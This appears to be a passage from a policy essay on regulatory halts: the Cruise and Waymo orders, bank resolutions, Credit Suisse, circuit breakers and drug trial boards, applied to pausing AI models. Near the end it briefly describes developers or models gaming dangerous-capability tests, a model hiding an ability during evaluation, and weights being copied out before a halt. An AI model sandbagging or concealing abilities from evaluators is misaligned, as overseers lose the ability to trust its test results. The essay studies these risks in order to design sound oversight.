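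The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and met Cruise again on the 16th. According to Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the report, Cruise heard at 2:35 p.m. on 23 October that a suspension was possible, and the order arrived at 10:28 the next morning. Cruise had about 20 hours' notice, but only a few employees knew of the possible suspension. The order took effect at once. Cruise had five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, and asking would not lift the suspension. The DMV published its grounds the same day in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise did not appeal and soon stopped its driverless cars across the country.

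Cruise had no formal hearing, but it had three weeks of meetings in which it could have told the DMV what it knew. One of the DMV's two grounds for suspending the deployment permit was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A hearing helps a regulator correct its mistakes only if the target is candid, and a target with something to hide can use the hearing to mislead the regulator into new ones. Cruise could also have avoided the order by taking its cars off the road itself. Its safety and engineering teams raised the question the day after the accident, but its chief executive and chief operating officer refused.

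Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a longer warning. In spring 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a voluntary recall to correct the software. It later began to resume the rides, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

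On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt in either incident. The DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). None of the published accounts mentions a warning that the order was coming, so Waymo may have had no warning other than the incidents themselves, the second of which happened five days before the ban.

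But it had known about the underlying problem for six months. A DMV spokesman told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the cars had entered construction zones again despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo had in effect already argued that new software would solve the problem, and the software had not. Another hearing would probably have added little, and road crews would have been at risk while it took place.

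The ban is also narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, and it can return to the freeways once it proves its cars recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A mistaken ban this narrow would cost the company less, so the DMV needs less procedure before issuing one.

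The DMV was slower to inform the public than it had been with Cruise. The freeway ban became public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The delay did little harm to Californians because Waymo had complied. But Waymo also ran on freeways in other states, where officials might have wanted to know at once that California considered the cars dangerous.

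## The case for telling a few people in confidence

Supporters of confidential notice would tell a few people about an order before it takes effect, choosing those who can check the decision or help carry it out. They accept that a general warning can ruin a halt, but also that a body that consults nobody makes mistakes and then lacks help. They would deliberately create a gap like the one in Waymo's case, where the company knew about its freeway ban six days before the public did.

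Bank regulators, judges and the organisers of drug trials already limit sensitive information to a few people, though they differ in whom they exclude. A bank regulator tells a bank's chief executive about a coming closure but hides it from depositors. A judge can hear the side that wants an order without telling its target. A drug trial's monitoring board keeps early results even from the company paying for the trial.

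### Closing a bank on a Friday

When depositors hear that their bank may fail, they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can cause the bank to fail. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on Friday.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits in American banks, tries to have a buyer ready for a failing bank before anyone panics. The FDIC describes the usual preparations in *The Resolutions Process* and the day the bank closes in *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*.

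1. The authority that licensed the bank writes to the FDIC that the bank is about to fail.
2. The FDIC contacts the bank's chief executive, obtains its loan and deposit records, and sends in 5 to 15 specialists to value it.
3. The FDIC lists possible buyers, and other regulators vet them.
4. The buyers sign confidentiality agreements, receive the figures and bid.
5. On closing day the licensing authority revokes the bank's charter and puts the FDIC in charge, and the FDIC transfers the deposits and other business to the winner.

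Regulators usually close a bank on a Friday evening, which gives the buyer a weekend to take over. The process takes about 90 to 120 days, much of it in secret and without notice to most of the bank's employees, according to GlobeSt's *The Devil's Triangle of Bank Failure Part 2* (2010). Bidders know for a much shorter time. The Texas Department of Banking's *Bidding on a Failing Bank* says they can expect a result within two to five days of bidding.

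Most depositors lose no money because of the secrecy, since the FDIC insures each of them up to $250,000. The chief executive has little reason to leak the plan, because a run would destroy the bank and some failing banks find a way to survive before the planned closing date. Depositors with more than $250,000 have more reason to object, because a warning would have let them withdraw their money, but the first to withdraw would have left the losses to everyone else.

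The method needs time, and Silicon Valley Bank failed too fast for it. Cadwalader's *FDIC Seeks More Bids for SVB Receivership Assets* (2023) notes press reports that the FDIC received no adequate bids on the first weekend. The list of people told can also be too short. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, said in October 2025 that its rules on who may bid were "too restrictive when it comes to large failures", according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). The FDIC has since published sample confidentiality agreements, which buyers can study before they receive any confidential information.

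### The Credit Suisse weekend

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, lost more than 100 billion francs of deposits in autumn 2022 after a rumour that a big bank was about to collapse. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) describes how officials then prepared for its failure. The finance minister, Ueli Maurer, and the chairman of the Swiss National Bank, Thomas Jordan, held informal "non-meetings" with Credit Suisse's chairman. In October they sounded out its larger rival, UBS, about a takeover. Maurer briefed the cabinet without written papers because he feared a leak.

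This kept the plan from some of the people who were supposed to check it. *How secretive Swiss sought to keep a lid on the Credit Suisse* (O'Donnell, Spezzati and Graham, 2024) reports that Marlene Amstad, who chaired the banking regulator, FINMA, often did not know about the non-meetings. The cabinet received its first documents only in February 2023, and did not hear what each option might cost until the day before it had to choose. The competition authority learned of the merger two days before the announcement and had no time to examine it. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) concluded that these gaps in knowledge may have prevented the authorities from acting decisively earlier.

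The final crisis began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, and officials met UBS that afternoon. On Thursday the cabinet adopted an emergency ordinance that allowed more state-backed lending. The ordinance took effect at 7 p.m., but the government did not publish it until Sunday. According to Reuters' *Switzerland's secretive Credit Suisse rescue rocks global finance* (2023), Karin Keller-Sutter, who had succeeded Maurer, said officials kept the extra support secret because a string of emergency announcements might cause panic.

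Credit Suisse was mostly left out of the negotiations. UBS negotiated with the government, and Credit Suisse's chairman learned the price only on Saturday evening. UBS was offering about 0.25 francs a share, compared with Friday's closing price of 1.86, according to Swissinfo's *How the Swiss ‘trinity’ forced UBS to save Credit Suisse*. The government also said it would change the law so that neither bank's shareholders could vote on the deal. Credit Suisse refused to sign. Officials threatened to remove its board, UBS raised its offer to about 3 billion francs in total, and the two sides announced the merger on Sunday evening, before Asian markets opened. The parliamentary committee judged that the merger had calmed markets and averted a possible international crisis.

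Credit Suisse's AT1 bondholders lost the most in its rescue and were told last. The bank had sold about 16.5 billion francs of these bonds, which pay investors extra interest because the bank can cancel them in a crisis. Shareholders normally lose their money before bondholders do, but here they received 3 billion francs and the AT1 holders received nothing. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* gives the times. At 4:24 p.m. on Sunday, Credit Suisse emailed the regulator FINMA, urging it not to write off the bonds and arguing that the bank was short of cash, not capital. Two hours later FINMA replied that it would write them off. At 8 p.m. the cabinet added an article to its ordinance to permit the write-off, and FINMA issued the order at 10:01. Bondholders received notice on Monday. FINMA published its reasons on Thursday, according to the Federal Department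 of Finance's *Timeline* (2024).

About 3,000 people appealed. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in the first of the cases (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). It held that the bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after a particular event, which had not happened because the bank still had enough capital. It also held that no statute gave FINMA a clear power to cancel the bonds, and that the cabinet's new article was unconstitutional. The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back.

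The court objected to the missing legal basis, not to the secrecy. But Credit Suisse, an insider with every reason to object, had emailed FINMA much the same point about capital before FINMA acted, and FINMA had allowed two hours to consider it. If the ruling stands, telling someone in confidence did no good because nobody had to stop and answer the objection.

The ruling may be overturned. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) described the case as still pending on 22 October 2026. The Supreme Court has recently favoured the government in related cases. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) reports that the court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026)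 reports that in October it also upheld the cancellation of senior managers' bonuses, which the lower court had thought the government could only suspend.

### A judge in place of the target

An ex parte order lets a judge check the facts without alerting the target. In US federal courts, Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for a temporary restraining order issued without notice:

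- The applicant must swear to specific facts that show the irreparable harm.
- The applicant's lawyer must certify in writing what efforts they made to give notice, and why the court should not require it.
- The order must state the date and hour, the harm, and why the judge acted without notice.
- The judge can extend the order beyond 14 days once, for good cause, or for longer if the target agrees.
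- The court must hold a hearing on any longer order as soon as possible, and the target can ask to end the first one on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows.

A private applicant must usually also put up money to compensate the target if the order turns out to be wrong. The US government is exempt, so its officials may apply too readily.

Because nobody speaks for the target, the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct require the applicant's lawyer to tell the judge every important fact the lawyer knows, including unhelpful ones. English judges can cancel even an otherwise justified order if the applicant held something back. Officials seeking a court order against Fable would have had to tell the judge that Anthropic thought the jailbreak was harmless.

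An applicant's duty to tell the judge all the relevant facts works poorly if the target never finds out about the application. In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The target of a secret wiretap usually has no chance to correct the record. A company whose model is halted knows at once, and within days it can show the judge what the applicant left out.

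Even an honest applicant may misjudge the effect on bystanders. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained an ex parte order to take over internet addresses managed by a small company called No-IP, because criminals were using some of them to control infected computers. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its technical error also disabled millions of legitimate addresses, by No-IP's count. No-IP said it would have blocked the criminals itself if Microsoft had asked. An AI model can have just as many innocent users, and a judge who hears only the applicant may not know what they use it for.

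### A board that sees the results first

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. Someone still has to notice if the drug is killing people. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring board, made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. FDA guidance describes roughly this order:

1. A statistician who does not run the trial breaks the code and sends the results so far to the board.
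2. The board discusses matters such as recruitment with the sponsor, usually a drug company, then asks everyone else to leave before it compares the groups.
3. The board advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. If the advice is to continue, the sponsor learns nothing about the results.
4. If the board advises stopping, the sponsor decides. It then tells the doctors running the trial, their ethics committees and the FDA, and the doctors tell the patients.

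The public may hear at the same time as the patients or later. The board needs strong evidence because each time it looks at the data, it could be misled by chance. If it checked the data on a useless drug five times and stopped at the first result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it would raise a false alarm about 14% of the time.

The last steps can take only hours. On Saturday 2 December 2006 the board overseeing a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib told the company that 82 patients on the drug had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial and announced the decision that day. The Women's Health Initiative, a US government study of hormone treatment in 16,608 women, was much slower. On 31 May 2002 its board recommended stopping, but the results did not become public until 9 July. The extra risk was small, about eight more breast cancers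 a year for every 10,000 women taking the hormones, so the delay probably harmed few of them. It is still hard to defend keeping people on a treatment for over five weeks after the board has advised stopping it.

Before a trial starts, the sponsor appoints the members of a monitoring board, checks them for conflicts of interest and agrees who will receive their advice, so the board can work quickly. Officials had no comparable group to consult on the Friday of the Fable halt. A standing panel of outside testers, already sworn to secrecy, might have compared Fable with weaker models that afternoon.

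### How often secrets get out

Confidential notice fails if the people notified talk, and some do. The evidence of leaks is best for financial secrets, because trading on a leak shows up in prices.

The economists David Lucca and Emanuel Moench reported in 2015 that American shares had risen by an average of about 0.5% in the 24 hours before scheduled Federal Reserve announcements between 1994 and 2011. This large rise does not prove that anyone leaked the decisions, since leaked bad news should push prices down. Gennaro Bernile, Jianfeng Hu and Yuehua Tang found stronger evidence of leaks in 2016. The Fed used to give its decisions to reporters in a locked room shortly before release. During those minutes, traders in share futures tended to bet correctly on how the news would move prices. The researchers estimated their total profits at between $14 million and $256 million. They found no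 such trading before the reporters received the news, which suggests that the leak came from sharing it with them. They also found none during similar lockups for jobs, inflation and growth figures, so a locked room can prevent leaks.

Officials leak too. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, resigned in April 2017 over a conversation with an analyst in 2012. The analyst's firm published confidential details of a Fed meeting a day before the official minutes came out. Lacker's role took four and a half years to become public, so the threat of punishment may not worry an insider much.

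Company secrets also leak. Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam studied 1,859 American takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012, and found unusually heavy options trading before about a quarter of them, though some of those traders may have just guessed well. Members of monitoring boards sometimes leak too. In 2008 Sidney Gilman, who chaired the safety committee for a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, gave a hedge-fund trader the disappointing results before their release. The fund made or avoided losing about $275 million.

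The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of insiders. Suppose each person independently has a 2% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 6% for three people, 45% for 30 and 87% for 100. The real cases loosely fit this pattern. Three people decided to end the Swiss franc floor, and the news did not leak. The Credit Suisse rescue involved two banks, their advisers and regulators in several countries. News of UBS's interest was out by Friday evening, and its first offer appeared in the Financial Times on Sunday morning.

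Leaks about AI halts may be harder to detect. An attacker who hears that a model is about to go offline may use it more heavily for an hour, without having to buy anything.

### Favourites and outsiders

Insiders can gain from what they know even if they keep the secret. UBS spent days discussing terms with the Swiss government while its rival Credit Suisse waited for news. The bond write-off then gave the merged bank an accounting gain of about 16.5 billion francs, which Credit Suisse had warned FINMA would be a "gift" to UBS's shareholders. Someone close to one of Credit Suisse's big Middle Eastern shareholders asked the Financial Times, as cited by Swissinfo, "What's the difference between Saudi Arabia and Switzerland now?" The officials could reply that no other bank was ready to take over all of Credit Suisse that weekend, which is true, but partly because of whom they had approached.

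The FDIC handles this better by asking several vetted buyers to bid for the same bank. Rivals can still gain from the failure, but they have to pay for what they get. An AI halt involves no auction, so a competitor that hears early can prepare to take the target's customers without paying for them. Officials who consult a competitor may also be unable to tell a real warning from one made for commercial advantage. Amazon's calls about Fable raised the same suspicion, even though Amazon had invested in Anthropic.

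It would help if the halting body kept a log of whom it told, when and why, and published it once the halt was over. The parliamentary committee could not establish how many non-meetings had taken place, let alone everything people had said. Outsiders would still resent having been left out, but they could check whether the people who were told had been useful or had only had good connections.

### Whom an AI halt might need

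Cloud companies have the strongest claim to early notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services, so Anthropic may need help from their engineers to shut off all access to a model at once. Cloud staff need to know which model to cut off and when, but not what is wrong with it. An hour's notice would often be enough. If the developer seems likely to refuse, the body ordering the halt may have to notify the cloud company without telling the developer.

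Hospitals need different treatment because a doctor using a model to review scans needs a substitute when it is halted, but a warning to every ward would soon reach the public. The halting body could tell one duty manager at each hospital to have the backup ready by six o'clock, without mentioning the flaw. It would be better still for hospitals to practise regularly without the model, since a drill reveals nothing about any particular halt. If the danger comes from anonymous users, the company can close public access first and then give hospitals a day's open warning, as long as it can tell their accounts from everyone else's.

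Before dismissing a chief executive, a board needs a successor who has agreed to defend the decision, and it may also need to tell the partner most able to undo it. OpenAI's board gave Murati and Microsoft too little notice to do much except react. A successor needs days to read the evidence and refuse the job if the evidence is weak. The board can probably tell the partner less than an hour beforehand, after the partner promises not to call the chief executive.

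## The case for announcing the triggers in advance, and what trading halts show

Confidential notice gives a few people an advantage over everyone else, and some of them leak it. Supporters of published triggers would give everyone the same information, long before anyone knows whom a halt will affect. The halting body would consult companies, customers and critics before any emergency about which events should start a halt, how long it should last and what should end it. When one of those events happened, the halt would begin at once, without further consultation.

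If the triggers were announced in advance, the target would already have had a chance to comment on the threshold, so it could dispute only whether it had crossed it. Officials would also find it harder to spare friends or punish enemies. But the people who write the rule would have to predict future emergencies, and anyone who saw a threshold approaching might act before it was reached. Stock exchanges have used halts with preannounced triggers since 1988 and have had both problems.

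### How American exchanges halt trading

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. A presidential task force recommended automatic trading halts, known as *circuit breakers*, and the exchanges introduced them a year later. A pause was supposed to give frightened investors time to think and let buy orders build up.

The halts now depend on how far the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies, has fallen since the previous day's close:

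- At 7%, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes.
- At 13%, it stops for another 15 minutes.
- At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day.

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

The exchanges needed several attempts to arrive at these numbers. Their first thresholds were fixed falls in the Dow of 250 and 400 points, which in 1988 meant about 12% and 19%. Share prices then rose so much that in October 1997 a fall of 4.5% stopped trading, even though the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed for 24 minutes before a further fall closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow dropped by about 9% and rebounded within minutes without reaching the first threshold, so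 the exchanges lowered all three.

The current halts were first used in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Exchanges and trading firms reviewed them a year later in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | S&P 500 reached −7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
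| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Even these automatic halts involved some private notice. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call before the index reached 7% and emailed staff at other exchanges and at the regulators. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard of the halt on the call. That took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in that time. An AI developer that relies on cloud companies to cut off a model could face a similar delay, and might want a similar call. The exchanges also rehearse their halts several times a year.

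The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the group's members run these markets or trade in them, and other researchers are less sure. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more widely just after trading resumed, though investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, said he saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and that it probably would have been fine without them.

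### China's rule lasts four days

China's main share index, the CSI 300, fell by 45% between June and August 2015. The securities regulator proposed circuit breakers, took public comments for two weeks in September, announced the final rule on 4 December and put it into force on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in the index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would close the market for the day.

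Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed after the 15-minute pause, and by 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market had closed. On Thursday the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after opening, and down 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

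China had done much of what supporters of published triggers ask for by consulting the public and giving almost a month's notice of the final rule. But it had consulted just after a crash and chosen thresholds that were far too tight for such a volatile market. In the United States, the index must fall six percentage points beyond the first threshold to trigger a second halt, and 13 points beyond it to close the market. In China, a further two points closed the market, so investors who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

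The market might have fallen a long way even without a circuit breaker. Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news came out that week, but investors were worried about a weakening currency, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

### Do traders rush to beat a threshold?

The suspected problem is that as prices fall toward a threshold, traders sell faster because they fear being unable to sell during a halt, and their selling causes the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) set out the theory. Suppose a pension fund has to sell 10,000 shares today. It would normally sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. If the index has already fallen by 6.5% and trading stops at 7%, the fund may sell all of them immediately. If enough funds do the same,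 the fall reaches 7% and trading stops.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, using a model where nobody panics. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100, pessimists think it is worth $90, and the two groups have equal wealth. While the market is open, the price is about $95. The optimists borrow money to hold extra shares because they can sell quickly if bad news arrives. They could not sell during a halt, so they sell the extra shares before it starts, and the pessimists will pay only $90. The prospect of a halt has therefore lowered the price by about 5% without any news about the company, which is enough to trigger a halt if the threshold is $92.

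The theory also suggests why regulators set thresholds too tight. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) pointed out in an earlier draft that a regulator will probably choose a threshold based on how often prices fell that far in the past. Those figures come from a time without circuit breakers, so they understate how often the new rule will stop trading.

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Most cover price limits on single shares or futures, since halts of a whole market are rare. Many use only daily prices, which cannot show what happened in the minutes before a halt. Two of the studies cover China's January 2016 halts, and their findings conflict.

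Jian and colleagues examined those halts minute by minute, using share-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index. They compared 624 minutes of trading under the rule, up to the first halt on each of the two days, with 2,700 minutes from the ten trading days before the rule began. The price of the main contract jumped suddenly in 1.6% of the minutes under the rule, compared with 0.48% before. The chance of a jump in the next minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point the index moved closer to the threshold. But ordinary price falls did not become more likely near the threshold, and ordinary volatility did not rise. The finding is also based on only ten jumps, and one of the three contracts they tested showed no significant effect.

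Chen and his co-authors tested their model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Trading and price swings increased as the market fell towards a threshold, and the swings grew faster as it got closer. This fits the theory, although markets that have fallen a long way tend to be volatile anyway.

*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges and found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt and push prices toward the threshold. Trading slowed as prices neared the threshold, and falling prices began to recover, whether or not the exchange had disclosed the threshold. If that holds elsewhere, a halting body would gain little by keeping its triggers secret. However, these interruptions last only minutes, so traders had little to fear from them.

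The Working Group also saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in the United States. It noted that on the four days when the index fell past 7%, it did not go on to reach 13%, and that on 11 March it fell by 6.07% but turned back before reaching 7%. This evidence is weak because under the current rules the index had fallen by 6% on only five days, and on four of them it went on to reach 7%. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a rush to sell before trading stopped.

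The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine halts in six countries that month. Prices moved faster as a halt approached, but in most cases fewer shares changed hands. Buyers may have been staying away, which can push prices down as quickly as a rush of sellers.

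A magnet effect is therefore most likely when ordinary bad news can reach the threshold and the halt that follows is long. China's rule met both conditions. The American rule has a high threshold and a short first halt, and any magnet effect there seems to be small.

Traders can always see how far the index is from the threshold, but users of an AI model would not have to see how close it is to a halt. A regulator could publish the condition that would take the model offline and share the latest measurement only with the developer. Users would then know the rule but not when to rush to use the model before a halt. The developer would know a halt was close, and might hurry to release a model or get a copy of the weights out before the next test.

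### Halts that depend on someone's judgement

American regulators and exchanges never relied on automatic halts alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a single company's shares for up to ten business days, usually because it doubts what the company has told investors or suspects manipulation. It does not announce that it is considering a suspension, partly to protect its investigation and partly to avoid harming a company whose shares it may decide not to suspend.

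The SEC once stretched this power by issuing consecutive ten-day orders that suspended trading in a Canadian company's shares for more than a year. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same grounds. The halt under the Fable order lasted 19 days, so a similar limit would have required officials to give new grounds after ten days or let the model return.

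Exchanges also halt trading in a company's shares when it is about to release important news. Subrahmanyam's *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, describes how this worked on Nasdaq in the late 1990s. A company had to send its press release to the exchange at least 15 minutes before publishing it. If the exchange's analysts thought the news would move the share price, they told the company and the other markets and stopped trading. Everyone then had time to read the news before anyone could trade on it. The company was the target of the halt, but it had nothing to gain by hiding news it was about to publish.

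Officials who are told to use their judgement have the advantage that they can consider more than one number. *Trading Halts or Price Limits* (Kim, Yagüe and Yang, 2003) compared the two methods in Spain, where the regulator could suspend a share and automatic limits stopped its price from moving more than 15% in a day. Volatility stayed the same after the regulator's suspensions but rose after a share hit its limit. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices narrowed after suspensions and widened after a share hit its lower limit. The regulator usually gave a reason for a suspension, whereas a small company's shares might hit the limit without anyone knowing why. That information may therefore explain much of the difference.

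Other evidence on discretionary halts is less favorable. Subrahmanyam's review describes a study of the New York Stock Exchange that compared halts with similar price moves in the same shares when trading had continued. After the halts, trading was heavier for three days and prices were more volatile for one, so the halts do not seem to have calmed the market. Outsiders also struggle to see why officials act. Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018), in *Why can’t I trade?*, found that American exchanges halted at least five shares on 97% of trading days between 2012 and 2015, yet the decisions behind the halts remained a "mystery". Discretionary halts can also lead to lawsuits, and the London Metal Exchange was sued after it suspended nickel trading in 2022.

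### AI companies' conditions for pausing

The leading AI developers have published something like thresholds of their own. Their safety frameworks typically name a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will need once a model has it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed 12 of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers wanted measurable signs of danger, a measurable level of protection for each, and a commitment to pause if the company could not provide that protection. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

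Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe". Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. An exchange that promised to consider stopping trading after a severe fall would have no circuit breaker. The scores measure only what companies have written, so a cautious company with a vague document does badly. But vague wording makes a framework useless as a trigger, because outsiders cannot tell when the company has crossed its own threshold.

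Companies also have a reason to stay vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. In the new version, it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. It would still delay development in some circumstances, chiefly if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

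Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also said that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

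Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had read a draft. He told Time he was worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Competition is also a weak excuse for Anthropic to break its promise to pause, because it already had competitors when it made the promise, and such a promise matters only when the company has something to lose by pausing.

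The history of trading halts, however, supports Anthropic's argument about acting alone. In October 1989, futures prices in Chicago hit their limits while the New York Stock Exchange stayed open, and trading in New York rose substantially. According to Subrahmanyam's review, when price moves in one market can set off a halt, investors move their trades to substitute markets, and the volatility moves too. American exchanges dealt with the problem by agreeing to halt together. A shared threshold that binds every developer would similarly address Anthropic's complaint, whereas dropping the threshold only removes the disadvantage to Anthropic.

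### What could serve as a price?

The S&P 500 works well as a trigger because an outside company recalculates it every second, anyone can see it, and no single trader can easily move it. The Working Group preferred a broad index to the price of any one traded product, which a brief shortage of buyers can distort. It also wanted a second, independent calculation in case the first failed.

No measure of an AI model comes close to this, but four might serve for some halts.

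| Measure | Why it might work | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The developer can estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies can check it | Divide the work among several smaller models |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | It is close to the danger itself | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly |
| Share of attacks that get past the safeguards | Outsiders can repeat the attacks | Block the known attacks and leave similar ones open |
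| Reports of serious harm | It counts real damage | Define harm narrowly, or report late, as Peloton did |

Computing power is the easiest trigger to measure, but a fixed threshold would go out of date, as the Dow's fixed-point triggers did, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Reports of harm arrive too late for the worst dangers. Attacks on safeguards are probably the best basis for halting a model already in use, since an outside tester can run the same attacks on several models in a day. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, which could supply the threshold.

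People often game a threshold by staying just short of it. Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, showed that well-informed traders would make smaller trades to avoid triggering a halt, and that small investors would pay more to trade as a result. An AI developer could likewise stop testing when a score neared the threshold. Volkswagen went further, selling diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A capable AI model might even hide an ability during tests without its developer's knowledge.

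Subrahmanyam's remedy was to leave officials some discretion, so that traders could not calculate exactly when a halt would come. For AI, a regulator could publish the ability that would trigger a halt and the score that counts as having it, but let outside testers choose the questions from a large secret set. Several tests would help for the same reason the exchanges chose a broad index.

Even a good measure would give less warning than a share index does. The S&P 500 has to pass 5% and 6% losses before it reaches 7%, so the New York exchange usually has time to open its conference call. A new model can already be past the threshold the first time anyone tests it. A developer would therefore need to test during training and agree on the steps of a halt before seeing any sign that it needed one.

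Published triggers are much less useful for removing a chief executive. A board could announce that it will suspend any chief executive who hides a financial interest, because it can check documents for that. But the case against Altman was mostly about a pattern of misleading colleagues. No number measures that, and a chief executive who knew of a rule against it could keep each incident too small to break the rule.

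## Does a warning let opponents defeat a halt?

Opponents who learn of an order early can defeat it by persuading so many people to resist that the halting body gives in, or by making the order useless before it takes effect, for instance by publishing a model's weights. Supporters of acting without warning and supporters of a hearing disagree about how often either happens. The best evidence on persuasion comes from military coups, and the best evidence on evasion from landowners and hospitals that knew a regulator was coming.

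### Why people back the likely winner

Suppose the 100 engineers at an AI company hear on Monday morning that the board is thinking of dismissing the chief executive. Ten are loyal enough to sign a letter threatening to resign. Another ten will sign once they see ten names, ten more once they see 20, and so on. If each group takes half a working day to notice the previous group's signatures, all 100 have signed by Friday afternoon.

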